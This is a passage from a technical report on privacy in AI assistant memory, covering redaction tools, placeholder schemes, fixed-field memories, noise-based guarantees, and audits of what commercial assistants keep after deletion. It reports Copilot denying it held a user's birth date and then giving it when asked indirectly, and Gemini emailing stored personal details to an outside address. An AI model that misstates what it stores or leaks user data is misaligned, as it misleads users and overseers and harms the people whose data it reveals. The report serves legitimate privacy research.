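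Hughes and colleagues found that models leaked less private information when they wrote an ordinary summary first and then anonymised it in a separate step. With this method, DeepSeek-Chat's summaries contained about 2 percent of the private words in the source documents. Adding examples of good summaries to the prompt improved the writing but made the two commercial models leak more.

### Checking and rewriting before storage

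A separate step between the summariser and the memory can reject or edit a draft. The simplest version looks for text in a known format, such as an email address. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented contact details and other secrets in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations by topic, and produced a summary of each group that quoted some of its conversations. Of the 52 groups that contained secrets, 50 had at least one secret in their summary. No secrets appeared after Mehta deleted everything that matched a list of patterns and withheld summaries of groups with fewer than 25 conversations.

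The list included the patterns of the planted secrets, which makes that result less impressive. Mehta also warns that pattern matching misses descriptions, such as a developer from a particular city who posted about a startup on a particular day. It would miss the line about the pharmacist for the same reason.

A language model can look for meaning instead. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) gave eleven models 514 texts, mostly company and government emails, with written policies on what the texts must not reveal. They had listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the originals, and they checked which of these a reader could still infer from the models' edited versions.

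Deleting sensitive words and phrases removed only 36 to 52 percent of the forbidden statements. Rewriting the whole text removed more, up to 81 percent after two rounds by GPT-5 mini, but only 38 percent of the permitted statements survived those two rounds.

GPT-5 removed 72 percent of the forbidden statements in its first round, and a second round raised the total to only 77 percent. If the second round had caught the same share of what was left, the total would have been 92 percent, so the model probably tends to miss the same things each time. A filter on a running summary checks the text again at every rewrite, and these results suggest that sixty checks by the same model might not be much better than two. However, the texts in this test were not summaries, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

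#### A gate on sensitivity

Instead of editing a summary, a system can refuse to store one that is too revealing. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, proposes a memory in which every note has a sensitivity score between 0 and 1. A summary may replace a group of notes only if

s̄ ≤ min(sᵢ) − τ

Here s̄ is the summary's score, the sᵢ are the scores of the original notes, and τ is a safety margin. The summary must score at least τ lower than the least sensitive note. It must also stay close enough in meaning to the notes it replaces.

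How strict this is depends on which notes the system groups together. Suppose the margin is 0.05. If a note about the son's illness scores 0.9 and a note about a drug shortage scores 0.2, a summary of the two can score at most 0.15, which should keep the illness out. But if the other note is about family counselling and scores 0.8, the summary can score up to 0.75 and might well mention the illness.

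When a summary fails the test, the system either requests a more cautious one or keeps the original notes and checks whether to delete them. The original notes reveal more than the summary, and they stay in memory until the system deletes them.

The guarantee also depends entirely on the score. Alqithami's design calculates it from patterns for contact details, software that recognises names, and classifiers for subjects such as health and finance, then adjusts it for context and the user's preferences. None of these measures how many people fit a combination of details. A town and a job might each get a low score, and a summary that contains both might pass even though only six of the world's 8.2 billion people fit both.

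#### Placeholders

Deleting a detail can make the surrounding text useless. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, describe a system that replaces private details with labels instead:

1. A small model on the user's own device finds private details in each message.
2. The device replaces each one with a label that shows its type, such as EMAIL_1, and stores the real value locally.
3. The provider's model reads the message, updates its memory and writes a reply, all using the labels.
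4. The device puts the real values back before the user sees the reply.

The researchers tested this with three memory systems and two sets of questions about users. Hiding everything their scheme counts as private lowered the systems' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Numbered labels that didn't show the type lowered it by 3 to 9 points, and asterisks by 8 to 42. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nothing turned the asterisks back into real values, so the systems couldn't answer questions about the missing details.

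When the device catches a detail, the provider never receives its real value. The best detection model had a recall of 87 percent on one dataset and 95 percent on the other, with partial credit for details it found but labelled imperfectly, so some details still reach the provider. The scheme also deliberately leaves general preferences and habits visible.

Chen and colleagues measured privacy by how accurately their model found private details, but did not test what another model could infer from the remaining text. A memory that reads "the user's son has ILLNESS_1 and sees a specialist in TOWN_2" still reveals that the user has a sick son. The provider knows less, but the device keeps the real names indefinitely, so nothing has been deleted from the system as a whole.

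#### Four remedies in the same test

Kaneko and colleagues compared remedies under the same conditions, using their simulated users and two of their models. They anonymised text with software by Robin Staab and colleagues, in which a model infers what the text reveals about a person and then rewrites it to remove the clues. They applied this either to each message before the assistant saw it or to each summary before storage. In a separate run, they left the text unchanged and told the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm any personal attribute unless the user raised it.

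Another model rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, meaning how well a reply served the current request, and on coherence, meaning how well it fitted and built on what the user had said in earlier sessions.

| | Attributes inferred from the record | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies that mention an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
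| Anonymise the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Anonymise summaries before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Tell the assistant not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Assistant doesn't read memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |

Memory raised coherence by 1.3 points, but anonymising the summaries removed 1.0 point of that gain. Anonymising cut the share of attributes that a model could infer by only seven percentage points, even though the software targeted exactly those 24 attributes. A model could still guess more than half of them from the anonymised record, but some of those guesses would have been right without the record.

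The instruction to the assistant reduced coherence by only 0.3 points and did not reduce helpfulness. It let the assistant use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred, which may be most of what makes memory useful. It also weakened the loop in which the assistant's assumptions lead users to disclose more. In a repeat with a different model playing the users, the instruction reduced leakage to about the no-memory level, both with Mem0 and with a system that looked up old summaries.

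This remedy changes how the assistant uses its memory. The summariser still writes the same kind of summary, and a model could infer 53 percent of the attributes from the record. The instruction would not bind anyone who obtained the record, and the operator could remove the instruction at any time, so the stored text needs its own limit. Anonymising the summaries as well might provide one, but the experiment did not test the remedies together.

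### Fixed fields

All of these methods depend on a model or a program recognising private information in free text. A form with preset answers avoids that problem. After each session the summariser chooses one preset answer for each field, and ordinary software rejects anything else.

Suppose the form has fields for the user's language, technical skill, preferred tone and units of measurement. With 20 languages, three skill levels, four tones and two systems of units, the number of possible memories is

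20 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 480

The form can therefore hold just under nine bits, compared with more than 2,000 for the pharmacist's summary in ordinary English. If the world's 8.2 billion people were spread evenly over the 480 combinations, each combination would describe about 17 million people.

The capacity bound applies whichever model fills in the form and whatever its prompt contains. Even a summariser that used the form to smuggle information into the memory could choose among only 480 values, so it could not store the name of the town. It could still misuse those values, for instance by choosing a gentle tone whenever a user has a sick child. Someone who noticed the pattern could then read the tone field as a sign of a sick child.

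#### Rare values

People are spread unevenly across the possible forms, though. Suppose one of the 20 languages is Icelandic, which has roughly 350,000 speakers. The other fields allow 24 combinations, so a completed form that includes Icelandic fits about 15,000 people on average instead of 17 million. The form's limit of fewer than nine bits is an average across users, so the language alone can supply 14.5 bits about an Icelandic speaker.

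The relevant population is also often smaller than the world's. If the assistant belongs to a hospital where 300 people use it, anyone with access to the memory already knows that the user is one of those 300. The form has 480 possible combinations, so if the users were distributed among them at random, about 54 percent would have a combination to themselves. If only one user speaks Icelandic, the language field alone identifies that person.

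A designer can fix this by requiring at least k users to share every combination of values, a standard known as k-anonymity. If too few people share a value, the software merges it with others or leaves the field blank. Mehta's rule about groups of 25 is similar, but it counts conversations, and one person could account for several. This approach disadvantages unusual users. Unlike an English speaker, an Icelandic speaker whose language becomes "other" has to ask for their language again in every session.

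#### Adding more fields

The form records nothing about what the pharmacist is working on, so the designer will face pressure to add to it. Suppose the designer adds eight age bands, 50 regions and 20 types of job. Together these multiply the number of combinations by 8,000, to 3.84 million, though none looks very revealing alone. If people were spread evenly, there would be about 2,100 per combination, but in practice some combinations would have far fewer.

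A free-text box for "other notes" would be worse, because it would bring back all the problems of an ordinary summary. The original four fields may be all a translation tool needs, but an assistant that helps someone plan hospital visits over several months can't do much with them.

### Noise with a proof

Fixed fields protect people with common values much better than people with rare ones. Random noise can protect everyone to the same degree. The relevant guarantee is called pan-privacy, and it means that a program's stored state would be almost equally likely whether or not the program had seen the data in question. For two possible histories A and B, one with the data and one without it, and any possible state m,

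P(M = m | A) ≤ e^ε × P(M = m | B)

and the same holds with A and B swapped. If ε is zero, the two histories lead to each state with equal probability, so reading the memory reveals nothing about which one occurred. As ε grows, the memory can reveal more. Differential privacy, a better-known relative, gives the same kind of guarantee for what a program publishes. Pan-privacy extends it to what the program stores while it is running, so it also protects against someone who breaks in or has a court order.

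#### One noisy bit

Randomised response is the simplest way to get such a guarantee. Suppose the memory uses a single bit to record whether the user has a seriously ill child. The program stores the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4.

Now suppose someone who suspects an ill child with a probability of 10 percent looks at the memory and finds a "yes". By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

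(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.25

A "yes" raises the suspicion from 10 percent to 25, and a "no" would lower it to just under 4. A "yes" is three times as likely for a user with an ill child as for one without, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. This one bit can't change the odds by more than a factor of three, whatever the reader already knows about the user, even if the user is the only Icelandic speaker in the hospital.

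#### Repeated copies

The protection gradually disappears if the program adds fresh noise each time it saves a copy, because every independent "yes" triples the odds that the true answer is yes. Two of them raise a 10 percent suspicion to 50 percent, and four raise it to 90 percent. If the program saved a new noisy answer after each of sixty sessions, about 45 would be correct, and anyone who saw them all could be practically certain of the truth.

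The program could avoid this by adding noise once and then copying the result. But it can't wait until session 60 to do so, because it would have to store the true answer in the meantime. Instead, it can work like this:

1. Before the first session, it stores a random bit that is "yes" with probability 1/4.
2. Whenever the user mentions the illness, it discards the old bit and draws a new one that is "yes" with probability 3/4.
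3. Otherwise it leaves the bit alone.

The stored bit is "yes" with probability 3/4 if the pharmacist has ever mentioned the illness, however often, and with probability 1/4 otherwise. The program never stores the true answer. But the guarantee covers only the stored bit, so anyone who can read the recent conversation can see a mention that is still in the window.

#### The assumption of a single intrusion

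This method works only if an intruder sees the memory once. The bit never changes unless the user mentions the illness, so anyone who looks twice and finds a different value knows for certain that the user mentioned it in between. The chance that the first mention changes the bit is

(3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.625

Someone who looked before and after session 2 would therefore have a 62.5 percent chance of learning about the illness with certainty. Adding noise in every session, whether or not the user mentions the illness, gives some protection against several intrusions, but each extra look still weakens the guarantee. Services that keep every old version of a memory allow as many looks as there are versions, so the proof would not apply to them even if the program worked perfectly.

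#### Why noise conflicts with personalisation

Noisy bits are very useful for learning about groups. If 10,000 users each have one and 3,000 of the bits are "yes", the operator can estimate the share of users with an ill child as

2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.10

or 10 percent, usually accurate to within two percentage points. The noise largely cancels out over thousands of people.

The noise doesn't cancel out for one person. If 10 percent of users have an ill child, three out of four users with a "yes" in memory don't have one, and an assistant that asked all of them how their child was doing would usually be wrong. If the designer reduced the noise so that memory held the true answer 99 percent of the time, a "yes" would be correct for 92 percent of the users who had one. But an intruder who read the same bit would learn as much as the assistant, and a "yes" would raise the intruder's suspicion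 from 10 percent to 92.

The same problem affects any memory with this guarantee, however much it holds. The assistant's replies depend on the memory and the current conversation. If two users send the same messages today, and the guarantee covers everything they said before, the assistant must be almost equally likely to give them any particular reply, even though a personalised assistant is supposed to reply to them differently. A small ε therefore helps hide who the user is but limits how much the assistant can adapt to that user.

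A weaker guarantee could cover each remark instead of the user's whole history. Suppose no single remark can change the odds by more than a factor of 1.1. A single mention of the illness would then reveal almost nothing, but fifty remarks about working with medicines could change the odds by a factor of up to 117. This seems a promising compromise, because an assistant could learn a user's regular interests while hiding things they mentioned only once. It would not hide the pharmacist's job if the pharmacist talked about work every week.

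Adding noise to sentences is also much harder than adding it to a bit. Alqithami proposes a limited use of noise in a memory made of written notes. When several notes are almost equally worth keeping, the system chooses at random which ones to drop, and Alqithami presents a differential privacy guarantee for that choice. The random choice can't disguise a note that stays. If the memory contains a line about the son's illness, a reader can be fairly sure that the subject came up, because otherwise there would have been no note to keep.

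### When the task needs the fact

Suppose that in session 60 the pharmacist asks which specialist centre treats the son's illness, and expects the assistant to remember what the illness is. The current conversation doesn't name the illness, so the memory has to contain its name, or at least enough information to identify the right centre.

Anyone who obtained the memory could give it to the same model and ask the same question. They would learn roughly what the illness is from the answer, even if the memory recorded it in some obscure form. A constraint that hid the illness from everyone who could do this would also hide it from the assistant. So if a task depends on a fact that identifies the user, and only the memory can supply that fact, no constraint can remove the fact and still let the assistant do the task, however good the summariser or filter is.

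Much of the usefulness lost in the tests came from removing more than privacy required. In Jeon and colleagues' test, the most thorough rewriting removed 62 percent of the statements that the policies allowed. Some of these may have been hard to separate from forbidden ones, but a more precise tool could presumably have kept many of the rest. The doctors in Hughes and colleagues' test left out almost every personal detail and still produced medical summaries. A designer should check whether the tool is removing too much before accepting that privacy requires this much loss.

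Tasks also often need less personal information than they seem to. To plan hospital visits around the pharmacist's shifts, an assistant needs the appointment times and the length of the drive, but not the diagnosis. A note saying "family appointment, Tuesday at 10, two hours away" would be enough. That note is still a cue, but it fits far more people than the name of a rare illness. Similarly, Kaneko and colleagues' instruction allowed the assistant to base replies on what users had asked for and preferred without mentioning who they were.

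The question about specialist centres can't be reduced in this way, because a vaguer description of the illness would lead to a worse answer. The designer can still decide where to keep the illness's name and for how long. It could stay on the pharmacist's device, as in MemPrivacy, but the device would have to send it to the provider whenever a question depended on it. Or the system could store nothing and let the pharmacist retype the name when a question needs it. That takes a few seconds each time, and the provider's model still receives the name.

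## Checking what a memory holds

A designer who tells a summariser to leave out a user's son's illness still has to check whether it did. They can read what the system has stored, or they can test the system by giving it known facts and seeing whether its later answers reveal them. Reading can turn up details that nobody would have thought to ask about. Testing works even when the memory can't be read, but it covers only the kinds of question the tester asks.

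### Who can read and who can test

| | Reading | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| User | The memory page, if the product has one | Questions to their own account |
| Developer using another company's model | Any summaries the developer stores, but not encrypted items | As many conversations with invented users as the budget allows |
| Provider | Everything it stores, including logs and old versions | The same, on any internal version of the product |
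| Outside auditor | The same as a user, unless the provider grants more | Invented accounts, within the product's usage limits |

A user who checks an AI's memory may not see all of it. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may leave out details, so something missing from the summary can still affect an answer. ChatGPT can also list sources under a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

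Even a complete page shows only what the memory contains now, so a fault in how the memory works can go unnoticed. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe such a case in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They built a chat companion called Lita and ran it for about a month with nine colleagues, who could list what it remembered about them at any time. Lita's software was supposed to merge each new observation about a user with similar earlier ones and raise its confidence in observations that recurred. It looked for similar observations by splitting the text into words at the spaces, but the observations were in Japanese and contained no spaces. The merging never happened, and the store discarded 73.6 percent of its observations.

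The participants rated Lita's recall of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale, because a separate store of facts did work. Lita's notes about itself had the same fault. Ikeda had checked a questionnaire against those notes four months before an audit of the logs and source code exposed the fault. A rule that removes health details after 90 days could fail in a similar way, and the stored text would look correct for the first 90 days. Only people with access to the logs and code can check whether such a rule runs, and for most products only the provider has that access.

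### Reading for more than names

Suppose someone checks the pharmacist's summary by searching it for names, phone numbers and addresses, and it contains these lines:

- Often works nights and wants dinners that keep in the hospital fridge.
- Asks about drug shortages.
- Drives two hours to a children's clinic every other Tuesday.

The search finds nothing, but the first two lines together suggest a hospital pharmacist. The third suggests a sick child and narrows down where the family lives for anyone who knows where the clinics are.

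Anyone checking a summary carefully therefore has to consider how many people match all of its lines combined, and what each line suggests about the user without stating it. People may miss these inferences, so it makes sense to also have a language model guess the user's attributes from the summary. Much of the text may not look like identifying information. For example, Dash and colleagues found notes on users' states of mind in ChatGPT's memory.

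A summary's wording could also carry information that a reader doesn't notice, so reading the summary can't fully prove that a detail is absent.

### Memories in a form people can't read

Developers who use OpenAI's encrypted compaction item cannot read what it holds. OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so even decrypting it might not produce readable text. Developers can only check its contents by asking the model questions and examining the answers.

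A user can't read stored activations either, but someone who has the model can, in principle, recover the text from them. For the usual kind of language model, under mild conditions, two different texts never produce the same full set of activations, so the full set contains enough information to identify the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that companies often treat activations as safe to share because they assume, wrongly under these conditions, that nobody can turn them back into words.

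*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested a method for recovering text from a model's activations. On GPT-2 Small, an early model, the method recovered every token in 100 texts of 20 tokens each. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes ways to reconstruct a user's input from stored keys and values, although the simplest works mainly on the model's first layer. The method for activations needs the model's weights, so a provider could use it on a commercial assistant but a user could not.

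So an operator that keeps all the activations for session 2 has more or less kept the transcript. Once a sliding window has discarded them, only their traces in later activations remain, and it would be much harder to learn of the son's illness from those.

### Testing five commercial assistants

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the long-term memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika from the outside, using free accounts. They ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. The main procedure had five steps:

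1. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes, such as a name, a home address, an illness and a credit score. The values were plausible but rare, to make lucky guesses less likely.
2. Each invented person revealed these attributes to each assistant while asking for help with everyday tasks, and never asked it to remember anything.
3. The researchers deleted the chats but left the assistant's separate long-term memory in place.
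4. They looked at the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered about them, and then asked about each attribute by name.
5. They deleted the long-term memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

Each set of questions was run three times. A language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human annotators on 99 percent of a sample of 500.

The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each check revealed at least once before the long-term memory was gone. Replika's total and the figures for specific questions are derived from the published differences and averages.

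| | Memory page | "What do you remember about me?" | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |

ChatGPT stored 67 of the attributes, including 75 percent of those about location, 86 percent of those about family and 91 percent of those about health. Details like these single out the pharmacist. No memory page showed a passport number, social security number or phone number, so a user who looked only for those would have found nothing to worry about.

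#### What the memory page left out

Specific questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory page. Much of that average comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed nothing. For the other three products the average gap was 14 points, and for Claude it was zero.

Claude's page and its answers to specific questions did not match, though. Each revealed 21 of the 26 attributes that the three checks found together. With ChatGPT, eight attributes appeared on the page or in the general answer but never in response to a specific question. Someone who wants to know what an assistant has stored should both read the page and ask the assistant.

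The result for Gemini is already out of date. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on 10 November that Google was adding a page that sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work and relationships. Users can edit or delete the entries and see a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge could open it in a browser with a free account elsewhere. Google (2026) states that users can also bring up the summary by asking Gemini what it knows about them. Jarin and colleagues finished their tests before the page appeared, so it is still unknown how much of Gemini's memory the page covers.

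#### How the question changes the answer

A single question can't show that an assistant has forgotten something. ChatGPT gave the correct value in only 35 percent of its answers to specific questions, but it revealed 71 percent of the attributes at least once.

The researchers also tried indirect prompts, such as giving the assistant a sentence to complete or a task that required the attribute. In one case, Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, but gave the date in response to an indirect prompt. No single type of prompt brought out every attribute that the others did.

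Gemini could also send emails on its own. When the researchers left all of its memory in place and prompted it to write to an outside address, it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once in its emails. None of the disclosed values had appeared in the current conversation. Gemini revealed more in the emails than it had when asked about its long-term memory, probably because it could still use the old chats.

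Refusals make the results harder to interpret. Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5 percent of its responses to indirect prompts, and these responses don't show whether the fact is in memory. The storage figures are therefore minimums, unless lucky guesses inflated them. Claude's low total may partly reflect how often it declined to answer.

#### Text that contains the word "remember"

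In a second set of accounts, the invented people asked for help with pasted emails or documents that contained their attributes and phrases such as "remember this". The share of attributes stored rose from 40 to 65 percent for Copilot and from 31 to 47 percent for Claude. Claude also began to store legal names, email addresses and phone numbers. ChatGPT and Gemini stored somewhat more than before, while Replika stored less. A user who pastes in a colleague's email for a summary may therefore add to the assistant's memory without intending to.

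#### No check for lucky guesses

Some correct answers could be guesses. To measure how many, researchers could ask the same questions from a new account that had never received the facts, or ask about attributes the invented person had never disclosed. Jarin and colleagues report neither control. They instead relied on rare values and gave wrong answers a separate label.

Using rare values makes a lucky guess unlikely for a passport number or street address, but it helps much less with gender or marital status, which have only a few possible values. An attribute also counted as stored after a single correct answer, so repeated questions gave the AI several chances to guess it.

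Guessing can't explain most of the results. Even after the researchers deleted everything, ChatGPT's answers mentioned one person's ulcerative colitis and work visa approval, which nobody would guess. But a control for guessing would matter a great deal for the study's lowest figures, which a few lucky answers could explain entirely.

#### After deletion

The next table shows how often each assistant correctly answered a specific question before and after the researchers deleted its long-term memory. The chats were already gone both times. Replika's figures before deletion are derived from the published averages. The last column is the average over both sets of accounts and both direct and indirect questions.

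| | Ordinary conversation, before | Ordinary conversation, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after | All questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | About 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

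Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion is unreliable in all five products. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT and Replika, which kept disclosing facts in both sets of accounts. It is much weaker for Claude after ordinary conversation. The marking model disagreed with human annotators about 1 percent of the time, so marking errors alone could produce a figure of 0.6 percent.

Deletion made almost no difference in one set of Copilot accounts and removed nearly everything in the other. Each figure comes from only two invented people, so a deletion that failed or stalled in one account could change it a lot.

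The 48-hour wait may also have been too short. OpenAI tells users that deletions may not take effect immediately. When a user turns off ChatGPT's access to old chats, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT drew from them for deletion within 30 days. Some of the facts ChatGPT disclosed could have disappeared later, and a second round of questions after a month would have shown whether they did. For Gemini, the option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only follow Google's instructions for deleting the chats.

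Deleting a fact from an AI's memory can leave a trace of it. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini to remove the fact that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could then no longer say how many cats Ellis had, but it remembered that Ellis had made a change about cats. If the pharmacist deleted the son's illness in the same way, a record of a change about the son's health would still hint at the illness.

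### What a clean test proves

Suppose the designer of the pharmacist's assistant invents 300 users who each mention a sick child, runs a separate conversation for each, and finds no trace of the illness in any of the summaries. That doesn't show that the summariser never records it. If it does so with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no leak in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which rules out any leak rate that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean result. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the solution of

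(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is very close to

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials show that the leak rate is probably below 1 percent. If a million users mentioned an illness, a rate of 1 percent would put it into the summaries of 10,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean trials. A single leak in the original 300 would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6.

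The same arithmetic applies when a provider has too many memories to read them all. If it reads a random 300 out of several million summaries and finds no cues, it knows only that probably fewer than 1 percent of all the summaries contain one, provided its reader can recognise a cue.

#### Trials that depend on each other

The rule requires independent trials. Asking 300 questions about the illness from one account would test a single memory 300 times, and the result could be different for another user. The thousands of sessions in the study by Jarin and colleagues have the same problem, since they cover only two invented people.

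A low error rate per conversation can also add up for one person. If the pharmacist mentioned the illness in 50 sessions and the summariser had an independent 1 percent chance of recording it each time, the chance of it being recorded at least once would be 39 percent. A designer who wants a guarantee for whole histories has to run them in full, and 300 histories of 60 sessions each would take 18,000 sessions.

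#### Questions that miss what is there

Asking questions can also miss facts that are in memory. If a question brings out a stored fact only half the time, 300 answers from separate accounts that don't reveal the fact still allow it to be in up to 2 percent of memories, instead of 1 percent. A designer can measure how often the questions work by first asking them of accounts whose memory is known to contain the fact. Without that check, an assistant that refuses all personal questions would always pass the test, even if its memory contained the fact.

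ChatGPT's settings can produce the same effect. A user can select "Don't mention this again" for an item in the memory summary. OpenAI says this makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the source. If the pharmacist selected it for the illness and then asked about the son's health, an answer that left out the illness might only show that the setting worked.

A clean result also applies only to the kinds of question tested. Three hundred direct questions would not have ruled out a leak through the indirect prompt that got the date of birth from Copilot. Similarly, a summariser that drops every planted canary may still keep a user's town or job.

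### When the format settles the maximum

The specification of a memory with fixed fields is enough to establish how much it can hold, without 300 trials. The four-field form has 480 possible values, so it can hold just under nine bits. This limit has no confidence level because it is counted rather than estimated, and it applies to every question, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The inspector still has to confirm that the software rejects every value outside the lists and that the system stores nothing else about the user. Both checks require access to the code and the storage, so a user has to rely on the provider or on an auditor the provider has given access. But these are checks of ordinary software, which is far easier to check than a language model's judgement.

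Testing can still show how the summariser uses the fields. A designer who suspects that the choice of tone has come to signal a sick child can invent pairs of users who differ only in whether their child is sick, and compare the tones the summariser chooses. Any such signal can carry at most two bits, because the field allows only four tones.

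## Confirming that discarded text is gone

Suppose every check of the pharmacist's summary comes back clean, and neither reading it nor questioning the assistant turns up the son's illness. The pharmacist's own words from session 2 may still exist, because "discarded" can describe three different situations:

| What the operator has done | Where the son's illness could still be |
|---|---|
| Stopped the model from reading the text | The stored chat, logs, backups and anything made from the text |
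| Deleted the text from storage | Summaries, saved memories, search indexes and old versions of them |
| Deleted the text and every derived copy | Nowhere the operator controls |

A derived copy is information that survives in a summary, index or other product after someone deletes the original text.

Summarise-then-discard ensures only that the model stops reading the old text. Developers use it to save space in the context window, which works whether the operator deletes the stored chat or keeps it for years. It also leaves behind a derived copy, the summary. If the operator later deletes the chat but not the summary, the summary may be the only record of what the pharmacist said in session 2.

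### Deleting the original but not the summary

Chen and colleagues, whose canary experiment compared what different kinds of summary retain, also tested what happens when a user asks a system to forget something. Using 50 chat histories, they tried to extract the planted canaries after the system had responded in one of five ways:

1. It deleted nothing.
2. It removed the canary from the stored messages only.
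3. It removed the canary from the messages and summarised the affected sessions again from the cleaned text.
4. It removed the canary from both messages and summaries, and dropped any entries left empty.
5. It replaced the canary with a redaction marker in both.

The table shows how often the researchers still recovered a canary from Gemma 3 12B.

| | Memory of full messages | Memory of key facts |
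|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 79% | 21% |
| Canary removed from messages only | 0% | 21% |
| Summaries rewritten, dropped or redacted as well | 0% | 0% |

When the memory consisted of key facts, deleting the original messages made no difference. The result was similar for GPT-4o-mini, at 22 percent, and for one-sentence summaries with Gemma, at 19 percent. All three methods that changed the summaries reduced recovery to zero on both models.

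The rate of about 20 percent is probably far too low for ordinary personal facts. Most canaries never got into the summaries, so there was usually no derived copy to leave behind. Most ordinary facts about users did get in, so deleting only the messages would probably leave facts like the pharmacist's job in memory.

The zeros are also weaker evidence of deletion for personal facts than for codes. The software had the exact string to remove, and the researchers counted a leak only if the model reproduced that string. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real deletion requests concern meaningful facts, which a summary can paraphrase, and that exact matching can't detect a paraphrase.

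Another reason redaction works better on a random code is that nobody can guess the code from the words around it. An illness is often easy to guess. If someone blacked out the illness in a note but left in that the boy must avoid phenylalanine, anyone with a search engine could work out that he has phenylketonuria.

The experiment covered only text. A memory system usually also stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let it search entries by meaning. When the software removed the canary only from the messages, it left the old embeddings in place. Chen and colleagues leave for future work what embeddings and caches might reveal.

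### Tracing a summary to its sources

An operator can delete derived copies only if it knows where they are. This was easy in the experiment because each summary covered one session. In a larger system, every time the software makes something from a user's text, it has to record what it made and which messages it used. When the user deletes a message, the software can use these records to find its summary and any embeddings, cached copies and old versions made from that summary.

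With a running summary, such a record soon stops being useful. Each version depends on the one before it, so by the start of session 60 the record would list 58 versions derived from session 2. The list would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the latest version still contains anything from that session. Deleting the latest version would erase everything the assistant remembers, but keeping it might leave the illness in memory.

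The most thorough solution is to go back to the summary from before session 2 and repeat all the later rewrites without that session. In the notation of Wang and colleagues' loop, the software sets M′₂ = M₁ and then calculates

M′ₜ = LLM(Sₜ, M′ₜ₋₁, P) for t = 3 to 59

Rebuilding the summary without session 2 takes 57 rewrites, and the result never draws on that session directly. But it requires the old summary M₁ and the full text of sessions 3 to 59, so an operator that promptly deletes old text for privacy can't remove one session cleanly.

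Even a full rebuild can put the illness back into the summary. If the assistant asked about the boy in session 5 and the pharmacist answered, session 5 also mentions the illness, and the new summary could pick it up from there. The pharmacist probably wants the fact deleted, not just the session in which it first came up. To delete the fact, the software has to search every session and derived copy for anything that reveals the illness, and the redaction tests by Jeon and colleagues suggest that models miss a good part of such material.

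The summariser could instead label each line with the messages that support it. It would have to update the labels at every rewrite, including when it merges two lines into one. Even with a 1 percent error rate per rewrite, nearly half the labels from session 2 would be wrong by session 60. A line that lost its label for session 2 would stay in memory after the pharmacist deleted that session.

It is simpler to keep a separate summary of each session and build the overall summary from those. Deleting a session then also deletes its summary, and the software rebuilds the overall summary from the rest. This takes more storage, but nobody has to trace a fact through dozens of rewrites.

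Claude's older memory system had a similar structure, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Deleting a chat also deleted its summary, and within 24 hours the system removed the chat from an overall synthesis of what Claude knew. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved most users to a system that saves individual topics during the conversation. In the new system, deleting a chat doesn't remove the memory entries that came from it. Removing them would probably be difficult, partly because a topic such as the user's family may draw on many chats, and deleting one doesn't settle what should happen to the topic.

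### What providers promise

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company normally deletes it from its systems within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same limit for Claude's consumer products. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) contains the rules for Gemini.

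| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat, if the user deletes it | Leaves storage within 30 days | Leaves storage within 30 days | Leaves the user's activity record |
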